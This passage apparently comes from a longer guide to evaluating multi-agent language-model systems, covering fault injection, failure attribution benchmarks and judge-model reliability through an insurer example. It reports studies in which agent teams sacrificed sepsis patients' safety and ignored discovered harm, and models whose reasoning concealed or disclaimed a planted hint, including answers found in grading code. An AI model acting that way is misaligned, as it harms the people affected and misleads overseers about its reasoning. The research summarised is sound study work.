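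According to the paper's abstract, designs with a correction loop neutralise "over 40%" of the faults that cause linear workflows to collapse. That figure appears to come from the gap between Table-Critic's and MetaGPT's scores on unworkable plans, which is about 45 percentage points at its widest. A gap between scores does not measure the share of faults neutralised. Table-Critic also answered questions while MetaGPT wrote programs, so the arrangement of agents is only one possible cause of the gap. A fair test would run the same tasks with and without the correction loop.

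Each task also ran only once per condition, with no unchanged reruns as a baseline. This matters most for Camel, which solved only 38% of its tasks with GPT-5 even without faults.

MAS-FIRE also measures what happens during a run:

occurrence rate = runs with a protective response / all runs with the fault

local success rate = runs in which the response fixes the fault / runs with a response

success rate = runs that reach the goal / runs with a response

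Suppose the insurer changes a number in the retrieved clause on 100 claims. The reviewer reacts on 60, corrects the number on 45 and reaches the right decision on 36. The reaction rate is 60/100 = 0.60. Among the 60 claims where the reviewer reacts, the correction rate is 45/60 = 0.75 and the rate of right decisions is 36/60 = 0.60. The last two rates differ because on some claims the reviewer corrected the number but kept a conclusion based on the wrong one.

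The occurrence rate can't show whether a system notices certain faults, although that is its purpose. The published rate for blind trust is 100% in all three systems because changing the prompt automatically counts as triggering a response, yet MetaGPT and Camel failed every task with this fault. The insurer should count a response only when the trace contains one, such as a repeated search or a message questioning the clause.

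A tool called llmmas-otel could supply those traces. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes how the tool injects faults into agent messages, model calls and tool calls, and records matching traces with and without the fault. Engineers still have to compare the two traces themselves.

### Chains, hierarchies and discussions

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025) compared three ways of arranging agents by putting mistakes into their responses in six systems on four tasks. A hierarchy, in which one agent directs two others that also talk to each other, lost 5.5% of its performance, while the other two structures lost 10.5% and 23.7%. Two safeguards were also tested, one that lets every agent challenge the others' outputs and one that adds an inspector to correct messages. With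 these, the systems recovered from up to 96.4% of the faulty agents' errors.

The insurer's reviewer does much the same job as that inspector but repairs only 30% of wrong drafts. The inspector's 96.4% is a best case, and planted mistakes may be easier to catch than an agent's own.

Agents that discuss a problem as equals need a way to settle disagreements. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) studied groups in which some members are Byzantine, meaning they may send the others arbitrary false information. Groups of language-model agents were more reliable than groups of traditional software agents across various network layouts. The paper also proposes giving more weight to agents with higher confidence. This would help only if their confidence is well calibrated, because an overconfident agent would pull the others towards its mistakes.

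### Why teams checked less than single agents

In all these experiments, some agent receives or produces something faulty, but a team can also fail when every agent does its part properly and nobody checks the whole. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied this by giving the same job to one agent and to a team of nine running on the same model. The team's project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another. The researchers tested five Anthropic models, with about 30 runs for most combinations of model and arrangement.

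In one task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Meeting the 95% goal meant catching at least 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, so the agents had to choose which goal to miss. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught.

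Teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the average score for teams was 59 percentage points lower than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, 5 points with Opus 4.1, and 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A model's results when working alone, or in a team on another task, therefore don't predict how its teams will behave.

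To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had a judge model read the transcripts and label whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, whether any noticed that it was missing patients, and whether any then tried to fix it. Teams tested and discovered harm less often. When they did discover it, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding in social psychology that bystanders are less likely to help when others are present.

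They then estimated how much each arrangement improved on the plain team, before and after holding those three behaviours constant. If the behaviours explain an improvement, holding them constant should shrink it towards zero. The table shows averages across the five models in the sepsis task.

| Arrangement | Gain in safety score (points) | Gain with testing, discovery and fixing held constant (points) |
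|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole system, with permission to change any file. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing the work. The document hardly affected testing, so it probably helped by making each coder more cautious. Using the lead and the document together worked most reliably.

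Reviews by a partner, other coders or the manager did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety, or requiring them to report concerns to the manager. The group chat closed most of the gap for Mythos Preview, but it had almost no effect for Sonnet 4.6 and did not help Opus 4.6.

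The explanation is weaker for the recommender, where the three behaviours account for only 16% of the single agent's advantage, and even that share could be chance. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random but could only observe the behaviours, so the effect of adding a safety lead is causal, unlike the 84%. The judge model also had each run's final score when it labelled the transcripts, which may have influenced the labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

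A higher safety score doesn't necessarily mean better work. A program that treats every patient, whatever the cost, gets a perfect score. The researchers use the single agent as their standard because they think it reflects how an informed, well-aligned decision-maker would handle the conflict. Each team ran on a single model, and all the models came from Anthropic, so the study can't show whether agents in mixed-model teams would check each other better.

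The insurer can look for the same pattern in its own traces. Suppose that on the 80 wrong drafts, the reviewer opened the policy 40 times, noticed a problem on 30 of those claims and fixed 24:

40/80 × 30/40 × 24/30 = 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.30

The rates can be multiplied this time because each one covers only the claims that passed the previous step. The first rate is the lowest, so the insurer should start by making the reviewer responsible for the final decision and giving it the tools to check the policy.

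### Scores for the whole team

*TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), a review of trust, risk and security management, introduces two scores for how well agents work together. The Component Synergy Score "counts or weights effective interactions between agents". Tool Utilization Efficacy combines measures of whether agents choose the right tools and call them with the right parameters. The review describes both scores in words but gives no formulas.

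The simplest formula that fits the first description would be:

synergy = effective handovers / all handovers

The insurer's 200 claims involve 400 handovers, one from retriever to drafter and one from drafter to reviewer on each claim. If a handover counts as effective when the receiving agent's decision is right, the score is (120 + 140) / 400 = 0.65. If handovers to the reviewer count only when the reviewer repairs a draft, the score is (120 + 24) / 400 = 0.36. Both readings are reasonable, so a published score means little without its counting rule. The 2025 text referred to the quality of the agents' collaboration, but the journal version, *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2026), says the score captures how agents enable one another. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit formula under the same name but credits it to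 a different framework, AAEF.

Tool Utilization Efficacy has the same problem. Suppose the insurer's agents make 600 tool calls, choose the right tool in 570 (0.95), and give the right parameters in 513 of those (0.90). The average of the two rates is 0.925 and their product is 0.855, and neither includes a penalty for unnecessary calls. The two separate rates are more useful to an engineer than either combination. The 2025 review suggests MetaGPT and a similar system, ChatDev, for trying such measures, but it is a conceptual survey and reports no tests of either score.

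The unified framework from Raza and colleagues does give a formula for its joint measure, the cumulative unsafe-action rate:

U = Σᵢ Σₜ vᵢₜ / Σᵢ Tᵢ

Here Tᵢ is the number of actions that agent i takes, and vᵢₜ is 1 if its action t breaks a safety rule and 0 otherwise. The result is the share of all the team's actions that break a rule.

Suppose the insurer counts every model call and tool call as an action, with 8 per claim and 1,600 across all 200 claims. If the reviewer discloses private medical details once on every claim, the rate of unsafe actions is 200 / 1,600 = 0.125. The framework's standard bands rate that as "adequate", although every claimant has suffered a breach. Adding two harmless searches to each claim would improve the rate to 0.10. The share of claims with at least one unsafe action would be a much better warning, because it is 1 in both cases.

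The formula also does not count harm that no single action causes. The drafter may be allowed to put the claimant's medical history in its notes for the reviewer, and the reviewer may be allowed to copy those notes into a letter to the builder. Neither step breaks a rule, so the rate is zero even though the builder has read the medical history. Raza and colleagues recognise this kind of risk and plan to add a measure for it.

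None of these multi-agent measures is in operation yet, including the joint rate. A system gets the lowest safety rating if a single agent's unsafe-action rate is 0.20 or more. The joint rate may become a similar veto, but only after someone has validated it.

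## Finding which agent and which step caused a failure

The insurer can see from a score for the whole team that something is wrong, but not which agent to fix. Failure attribution identifies the agent and the step that caused a run to fail. It is the multi-agent form of explanation. The engineer looks for the agent whose action led the team to a wrong result, rather than the words or reasons that led one model to its output.

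### The decisive error

A failed run usually contains several mistakes, some of them harmless. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds:

Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with agent i's action at step t corrected) = 0; otherwise Δ(i, t) = 0

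A step counts as a possible cause if correcting it would have prevented the failure, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted to fit the correction. If several steps qualify, the earliest is the decisive error. Suppose a retriever misses the clause covering burst pipes in an insurance policy, a drafter refuses a claim for a flooded kitchen, and a reviewer approves the refusal. Correcting any of these actions might have prevented the wrongful refusal, so the decisive error is the retriever's search, which came first.

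Two measures compare a method's answers with labels from experts:

agent accuracy = failures where the method names the right agent / all failures

step accuracy = failures where the method names the right step / all failures

Step accuracy is usually lower, because an agent may act many times in one run.

Zhang and colleagues also built the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, from logs of 184 failures in 127 multi-agent systems. 126 of the logs are short, with at most 10 steps, and come from teams that a program assembled for each task. The other 58 logs are mostly much longer, with up to 130 steps, and come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled those by discussion.

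### Three ways to read a log

The simplest method is to give a model the whole log at once and have it identify the agent and step. A second shows the model one step at a time and stops when the model labels a step as a mistake. In binary search, the model labels one half of the log as containing the mistake, then repeats this on that half until one step remains. Zhang and colleagues tested all three with GPT-4o. The table shows the results when the model wasn't given the correct answer to the task.

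| Method | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

On the short logs, all three methods found the step less often than guessing would. Access to the correct answer helped the step-by-step method most, raising its step accuracy on those logs to 25.5%. The paper's abstract reports 53.5% agent accuracy and 14.2% step accuracy for "the best method", but the first figure is the average for the method that reads the whole log, and the second is the average for the step-by-step method.

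The methods were better at describing many failures together than at diagnosing single ones. On the long logs, all three identified the same agent as most often at fault, and it matched the experts' finding. An insurer could therefore use a tool that is often wrong about individual claims to learn which agent to work on first.

### What fuller traces add

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. If the drafter's refusal never mentions burst pipes, a reader can't tell from the output whether the drafter ignored the clause or never received it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from outputs alone. They collected 220 new failures from three systems, with full traces, and removed parts of the traces to see which ones mattered for attribution.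 The method was given the correct answer in this test.

| What the method could read | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and system details, such as each agent's configuration | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Everything | 66% | 30% |

The 76% gain in step accuracy that the paper reports is a relative increase, equal to 13 percentage points. Without the correct answer, the scores with full traces fell to 59% and 26%. An insurer that omits message text from its traces, as OpenTelemetry does by default, therefore makes its failures considerably harder to diagnose.

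Even a full trace helps much more with some failures than others. In Magentic-One's runs, the method found 52% of decisive steps in the last third of the run but only 8% of those in the first third, probably because early planning mistakes show up only later. The trace also omits reasoning that a supplier hides, and *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) points out that the true cause may lie in those hidden steps and become visible only afterwards.

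### Building a graph of causes

A log lists steps in time order but doesn't show which earlier results each step used. Several newer methods reconstruct those links as a graph. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the step where the failure becomes visible and traces back through the information that step relied on. A model then goes forward through the linked steps and marks where an error enters, where later steps pass it on, and where an agent corrects it. A separate search looks for loops in which agents keep repeating an action without progress. The two searches produce up to four suspected causes, and the model judges whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure.

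Without access to the correct answer, this method identified the responsible agent in 74.1% of the long logs and the responsible step in 32.8%. Its step accuracy was 3.45 percentage points higher than that of CHIEF, an earlier graph-based method, but this is a difference of only two logs out of 58.

A link between two steps doesn't show whether the second used the first correctly. In one run described in *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. BLADE therefore audits the handovers that seem to matter most. A model labels each one as faithful use, a new error, an inherited error or a repair, then rereads the whole log with these findings. Any step can still be chosen as the cause of the failure,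 which offers some protection against the misread links that *DeFA* (2026), another graph-based method, lists among its own limitations.

In tests on four sets of failures, the links alone improved results on three and made them slightly worse on the fourth. Adding the audits raised step accuracy by another 2.4 to 3.4 points on all four. The choice of model made a larger difference. BLADE's model found the right step in 50% of the short logs by reading each one whole, compared with 13.5% for GPT-4o in 2025. The full BLADE procedure raised that 50% to 54%.

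Guo and colleagues also tested BLADE on Who&When Pro, in which researchers planted the errors. For Magentic-One, it found the right step in 80.9% of runs with planted errors and 31.0% of runs with natural ones. Planted errors may be easier to spot. The runs in Who&When Pro are also short. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) reports that they average 7.5 steps, compared with 156 for its own 1,140 natural failures. In 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs, comparing each step with another field in the log revealed the planted error, so Guo and colleagues removed that field before testing. An insurer should ask for a tool's results on natural failures before buying it.

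### Looking inside the model that makes the diagnosis

A model's internal activations may contain information about the failing step that doesn't reach its answer. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to these activations, to identify the failing step. On the short logs, a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B reached a step accuracy of 47.6%, compared with 14.3% for the best of three prompting methods on the same model. They then strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that attend to the failing step and the parts that write the answer, which raised the step accuracy of the model's answers to 30.2%.

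They call the difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap". That name is a little too strong, because the probe learned from labelled failures and the prompted model didn't. Some of the probe's advantage may come from learning what kinds of steps experts tend to blame.

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, avoid training on labels. They compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful outputs:

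step score = log(probability of the step after training / probability before training)

A step's score combines the scores of its tokens. A low score suggests that training taught the model to avoid such a step. This scoring method came close to the step accuracy of a method trained specifically for attribution. Both approaches need access to a model's internals or token probabilities, but the insurer could run an open-weight model on its logs even if its agents use closed models.

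### Replaying the run with one step corrected

All these methods use the log to estimate what a correction would have done. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a label based only on a transcript can't separate a cause from something that merely occurred in the same run. To test a suspected cause, an engineer restores the state from before that step, changes the step and lets the agents continue.

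Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, turn this into a score. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The original agent then continues five times from the replacement and five times from its own original action, which serves as a placebo:

repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

Suppose the engineer adds the burst-pipe clause to the retriever's search result and reruns the rest of the pipeline ten times. The pipeline decides the claim correctly in 8 runs, compared with 1 in 10 with the original result, so the repair score is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. A perfect score would be unlikely even if the retriever was the only agent at fault on this claim, because the pipeline correctly decided only 134 of the 160 test claims for which it had the right clauses.

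Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures by single agents in the simulated back office of an online shop. The models were told that each run had failed but not why. Grok 4.7 had the highest repair score, 51.3 percentage points, but no difference between any two models was statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Canale and Soulis also cite a finding that always blaming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks. That shortcut worked poorly here, as forcing a strong model to act at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points. A successful repair shows a step where the run could have been saved, which may be later than the first mistake.

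Replay works only if the restored state matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies of each state behaved alike, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files omitted the position in the random sequence that decided when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original. An engineer should therefore compare an unedited replay with the original run before trusting an edited one.

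### The best scores so far

The table gives the best results on Who&When as of late 2026. The last two rows come from Zheng and colleagues, who asked the models directly.

| Method | Saw the correct answer? | Long logs: agent / step | Short logs: agent / step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIEF | No | 72.4% / 29.3% | 68.8% / 45.6% |
| Liao and colleagues | No | 74.1% / 32.8% | 66.7% / 50.0% |
| BLADE | No | 58.6% / 31.0% | 66.7% / 54.0% |
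| Claude Opus 5 | Not stated | 82.1% / 35.7% | 66.7% / 50.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not stated | 78.6% / 39.3% | 61.9% / 46.0% |

Among methods that certainly didn't see the correct answer, the best agent accuracy is 74% on long logs and 69% on short ones, and the best step accuracy is 33% on long logs and 54% on short ones. The Claude results on long logs are higher, but judging by the percentages, the test set had only 28 long logs, so each one changes accuracy by 3.6 points. On the separate benchmark with full traces, the best method reached 67% agent accuracy and 33% step accuracy with the correct answer, and 61% and 28% without it. That method included replay, which added 3 points of step accuracy when the answer was available.

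### Sixty wrong decisions

Suppose the insurer runs an attribution tool on its 60 wrong decisions, and the tool names the right agent in 36 and the right step in 18:

agent accuracy = 36 / 60 = 0.60

step accuracy = 18 / 60 = 0.30

Guessing which of the three agents caused the failure would be right about 20 times (an accuracy of 0.33). The 95% interval for the tool's agent accuracy is about 0.48 to 0.72, well above guessing, so the tool looks useful. Guessing which of the eight model and tool calls on each claim caused the failure would have an accuracy of 0.125.

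The three agents don't fail equally often. Of the 60 wrong decisions, 34 began with the retriever and 22 with the drafter, and in the other 4 the reviewer made a correct draft wrong. Naming the retriever every time would be right in 34 cases, almost as many as the tool's 36. If the tool correctly identified 30 of the retriever's 34 failures, it found the right agent in only 6 of the other 26, which is worse than guessing at random among the three. The insurer should report accuracy separately for each agent and compare the tool's overall accuracy with the score from always naming the agent that fails most often.

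### When the retriever errs and the reviewer misses it

On those 34 claims, the retriever made the first mistake, but the reviewer had a chance to catch it. Zhang and colleagues would blame the retriever, because its error was the earliest decisive one. Chen and colleagues blame the step at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent is explicitly responsible for checking the work, failure isn't inevitable until that agent misses the error, so they would blame the checker.

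The insurer's 60 failures could therefore produce three different sets of labels:

| Rule | Retriever | Drafter | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame the earliest decisive error | 34 | 22 | 4 |
| Blame the missed check; the reviewer must catch only reasoning errors | 34 | 0 | 26 |
| Blame the missed check; the reviewer must catch every error | 0 | 0 | 60 |

A tool that attributes every failure to the retriever would have an agent accuracy of 0.57 under the first two rules and zero under the third, so scores from benchmarks with different rules are not comparable. For repairs, recording both the first error and the last missed chance to stop it is more useful, because the insurer may want to improve the search as well as the review.

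Sometimes no agent is at fault. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises ruling out the evaluator and the environment before blaming an agent. The retriever may have correctly searched a database that held last year's policy, or the adjusters' answer may be wrong.

### Whether experts agree on one culprit

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) tests the assumption that each failure has a single cause. Its benchmark, MP-Bench, contains 289 runs. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure and explained what the agent should have done instead. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Some disagreements were about strategy. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts starting with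 code.

This shows that experts often disagree without a rule to follow, but some answers may still be better than others. When only one expert marked a step, the other two may have missed it, or the one may have been wrong. Chen and colleagues gave their annotators a rule for assigning blame. Before any discussion, agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two studies measured agreement differently, but the shared rule probably explains some of the higher consistency.

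In and colleagues ranked the steps in each run by how many experts had marked them, then asked models for their own rankings. The score, nDCG, gives more credit for placing widely marked steps near the top:

nDCG = Σ (g_k / log₂(k + 1)) / the same sum for the ideal ranking

Here g_k is the credit for the step the model puts in position k. Suppose all three experts mark the retriever's search and two mark the reviewer's approval, so the steps earn credits of 1 and 2/3. A model that lists these two steps with the reviewer's approval first scores about 0.91. A benchmark that accepts only the retriever's search would give the same model zero for putting the reviewer first.

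On runs from hand-built teams, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, against 0.13 for random rankings. On runs from automatically assembled teams, it scored 0.79, against 0.31. Combining models from different families gave scores of up to 0.50 and 0.82, respectively. In and colleagues conclude that the models were already capable of the task, and that results on Who&When were near random because it allows only one culprit per failure.

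Better models and more forgiving scoring rules have both contributed to the improvement. Who&When still counts only one step per failure as correct, and newer models find that step in about half of the short logs, where GPT-4o did worse than guessing.

### What a claimant can learn from attribution

A correct attribution, such as "Our search missed the clause that covers burst pipes", would give the claimant with the flooded kitchen a specific explanation that they could check against the policy. It would also give the insurer a reason to decide the claim again and look for other claims that failed in the same way.

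However, attribution begins only after someone has established that the decision was wrong. These benchmarks consist of known failures, while a claimant who has just been refused usually has to show that the refusal was a mistake. Attribution also doesn't explain why a correct refusal was correct or why the retriever missed the clause. Blaming the retriever doesn't relieve the insurer of responsibility, since the insurer chose the agents and sent the letter.

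With a step accuracy of 0.30, the tool would identify the wrong step in 42 of the 60 cases. Chen and colleagues regard attribution as a task for developers, who can test a suspected cause and discard it if it is wrong. A claimant can't do that, so the insurer should replay the claim to confirm the cause before stating that cause in a letter.

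## How far automated judges and evaluation tools can be trusted

The insurer can buy or download software for many of the measurements instead of programming every one itself. Much of that software relies on judge models, so the insurer also needs to know how often those models are wrong.

### What the tools measure

For *Coverage of LLM Trustworthiness Metrics in the Current Tool Landscape*, Helmer, Stein and colleagues at Germany's Fraunhofer IAIS institute searched an OECD catalogue and the research literature in April 2025 for ways to monitor language-model systems in use. They selected 43 metrics and 23 tools, and matched each metric to one or more of eight objectives. Robustness had 28 metrics, explainability 10 and transparency 7. The transparency count is generous because it includes G-Eval and DAG, general methods that score text against any criterion the user writes and that the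 researchers count under all eight objectives.

Toxic language detection was the most widely available metric, offered by nine of the 23 tools. Prompt injection, leaks of private information, answer relevance, and groundedness (under the name "faithfulness") were each covered by six. All five metrics rely on judge models. Eleven metrics appeared in no tool, including two that check whether an agent calls the right tools and reaches its goal. That count is probably a little too high, because for at least three of the 11, Helmer and colleagues cite the documentation of Ragas or Giskard, which are both among the 23 tools.

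Evaluation tools have since added more features for agents. DeepEval's *Changelog 2025* (2025) lists new metrics for task completion and correct tool use, as well as OpenTelemetry support. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists several tools for recording and inspecting agents' runs, such as Langfuse and AgentOps. The data platform Snowflake added agent evaluation to its product in March 2026 (Snowflake's *Cortex Agent evaluations*, 2026). Since August, its users have been able to fix the version of each metric so that updates to the metric don't affect their scores (Snowflake's *Version targeting for Cortex Agent and Cortex Analyst evaluations*, 2026).

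Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI had agreed to buy Promptfoo, one of the 23 tools. OpenAI plans to keep developing the open-source version, but an insurer using Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with a competitor's should know who owns the tool.

Measures of transparency are less developed. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) still classes trace completeness and provenance accuracy as proposed metrics without agreed definitions. The insurer can buy software that collects traces, but it has to define a complete trace itself.

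### How a judge model produces a score

In the simplest case, the judge model receives an output, any sources and a written criterion, and returns a label or a rating. It can also compare two outputs and pick the better one.

To measure groundedness, DeepEval has a model list the claims in an answer and then check each one against the retrieved text. In a newer mode, another model does the checking by answering one yes-or-no question per claim. A claim passes if the probability of "yes" is above 0.65, fails if it is below 0.35, and is borderline in between. Errors in listing the claims carry over to the checking, because a claim that isn't listed is never checked.

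Tools also use the same name for different rules. In the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, an answer is faithful if the sources support every claim, while DeepEval requires only that the sources don't contradict the answer. Suppose a letter tells the claimant that a plumber inspected the kitchen on 3 March, and nothing in the file mentions a plumber. That statement fails under the OECD's rule and passes under DeepEval's.

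### Errors that judges make

The largest recent comparison, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), covers about 541,000 judgments from 21 models. These models mostly compared pairs of answers for which people or an answer key had already identified the better one.

Norman and colleagues tested judges for position bias by showing them each pair of answers in both orders. A judge with no position bias would choose the first answer half the time overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, while Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away. Qwen was also the most repeatable judge, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but useless, so repeating a judgment can't reveal position bias the way swapping the answers can.

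Norman and colleagues conclude that length bias has become small, at least with their instructions, because the correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. With 2,391 pairs, chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.02, so the differences between judges on this measure are no larger than chance would produce. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found more variation among five judges. Most favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, all five usually chose the complete version, correctly.

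Judges may favour their own text. This bias is hard to measure because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a model may prefer its own text simply because that text is better. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) replaced a Claude Haiku judge with a Claude Sonnet one, and the scores changed more for Haiku's answers than for Llama's. That could be self-preference or a difference in how the two models write. Telling the judge who wrote a text can also bias it, according to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), so the insurer should remove model names before scoring.

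Helmer and colleagues describe automated judges as very sensitive to their prompts. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

A judge that does well on one kind of task may do badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges for agreement with the reference labels on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers. Norman and colleagues turned off extended reasoning in the models that have it, so those models might judge differently in normal use.

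### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose a judge model and an adjuster each label the insurer's 200 test letters as clear or unclear.

| | Judge: clear | Judge: unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjuster: clear | 145 | 15 | 160 |
| Adjuster: unclear | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

They agree on 160 letters, or 80%. But a judge that called every letter clear would also agree with the adjuster on 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

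κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two raters labelled independently at their usual rates. The adjuster calls 80% of letters clear and the judge 85%, so p_e = 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.31, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A judge that called every letter clear would score 0.

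Kappa depends on how common each label is, so the insurer should publish the four counts with it. These counts show that the judge accepts 25 of the 40 unclear letters, which matters more to claimants than either summary figure.

In Norman and colleagues' study, the judge with the highest kappa on MT-Bench had 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. Chance agreement, which they give as the reason for such gaps, can explain only part of this one, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77 if three labels were equally common, as they assume. Much of the remaining difference is probably due to ties, since the percentage leaves out pairs that people rated as ties and kappa apparently includes them.

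### Three classifiers and 10,276 reasoning traces

The choice of judge can change a study's conclusions. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, took 10,276 cases in which a planted hint had changed a model's answer. Three classifiers then decided whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint:

- A keyword search looked for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and found acknowledgements in 74.4% of cases.
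- A combined method ran the same search, then had three language models vote on the cases without a match. Its rate was 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. Its rate was 69.7%.

The table compares the last two by kind of hint.

| Hint | Combined method | Sonnet judge | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model's own earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
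| Answer in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Answer in the grading code | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
| Improperly obtained answer | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| All | 82.6% | 69.7% | 0.28 |

The keyword figure is less certain than the other two. Young's results by model do average about 74%, but those by hint average about 82%, even though both breakdowns are supposed to cover the same cases.

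The choice of classifier also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 under the combined method and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. An insurer choosing the most open model for its drafter could pick a different supplier depending on the classifier.

If the two classifiers had the same standard and made random mistakes at similar rates, their disagreements would fall about equally in both directions. For opinion hints, the combined method alone found an acknowledgement in 883 cases, and Sonnet alone in 2. McNemar's test compares such counts:

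χ² = (883 − 2)² / (883 + 2) ≈ 877

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance only 5% of the time.

Young's examples suggest why the counts are so lopsided. A model might write that the professor suggested B, analyse the chemistry and report that it "also" arrives at B. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement because the reasoning mentions the professor, but Sonnet doesn't, because the reasoning presents the professor's view as irrelevant to the conclusion. Young concludes that neither classifier is wrong, since one measures mention and the other dependence.

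This is convincing for opinion hints. But in general, lopsided disagreement could also mean that one classifier is too strict or too lenient about the same property, and Young had no human labels to check this. The disagreements on metadata hints look more like a mixture, with 151 in one direction and 297 in the other.

More traces would reduce random error, but they can't reconcile two classifiers that measure different things, so the insurer has to choose what to measure. In its hint test, the drafter switched to the hinted decision on 40 claims and credited the adjuster's opinion on 14 of them. If a keyword search finds the adjuster mentioned on 30, the mention rate is 0.75 and the credit rate is 0.35. The insurer wants to know whether the drafter's reasoning discloses the influence, so it should use the stricter figure, 0.35. Reasoning that mentions the adjuster but then claims independence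 is misleading in the way the test is meant to detect.

### Whether a score supports the claim made for it

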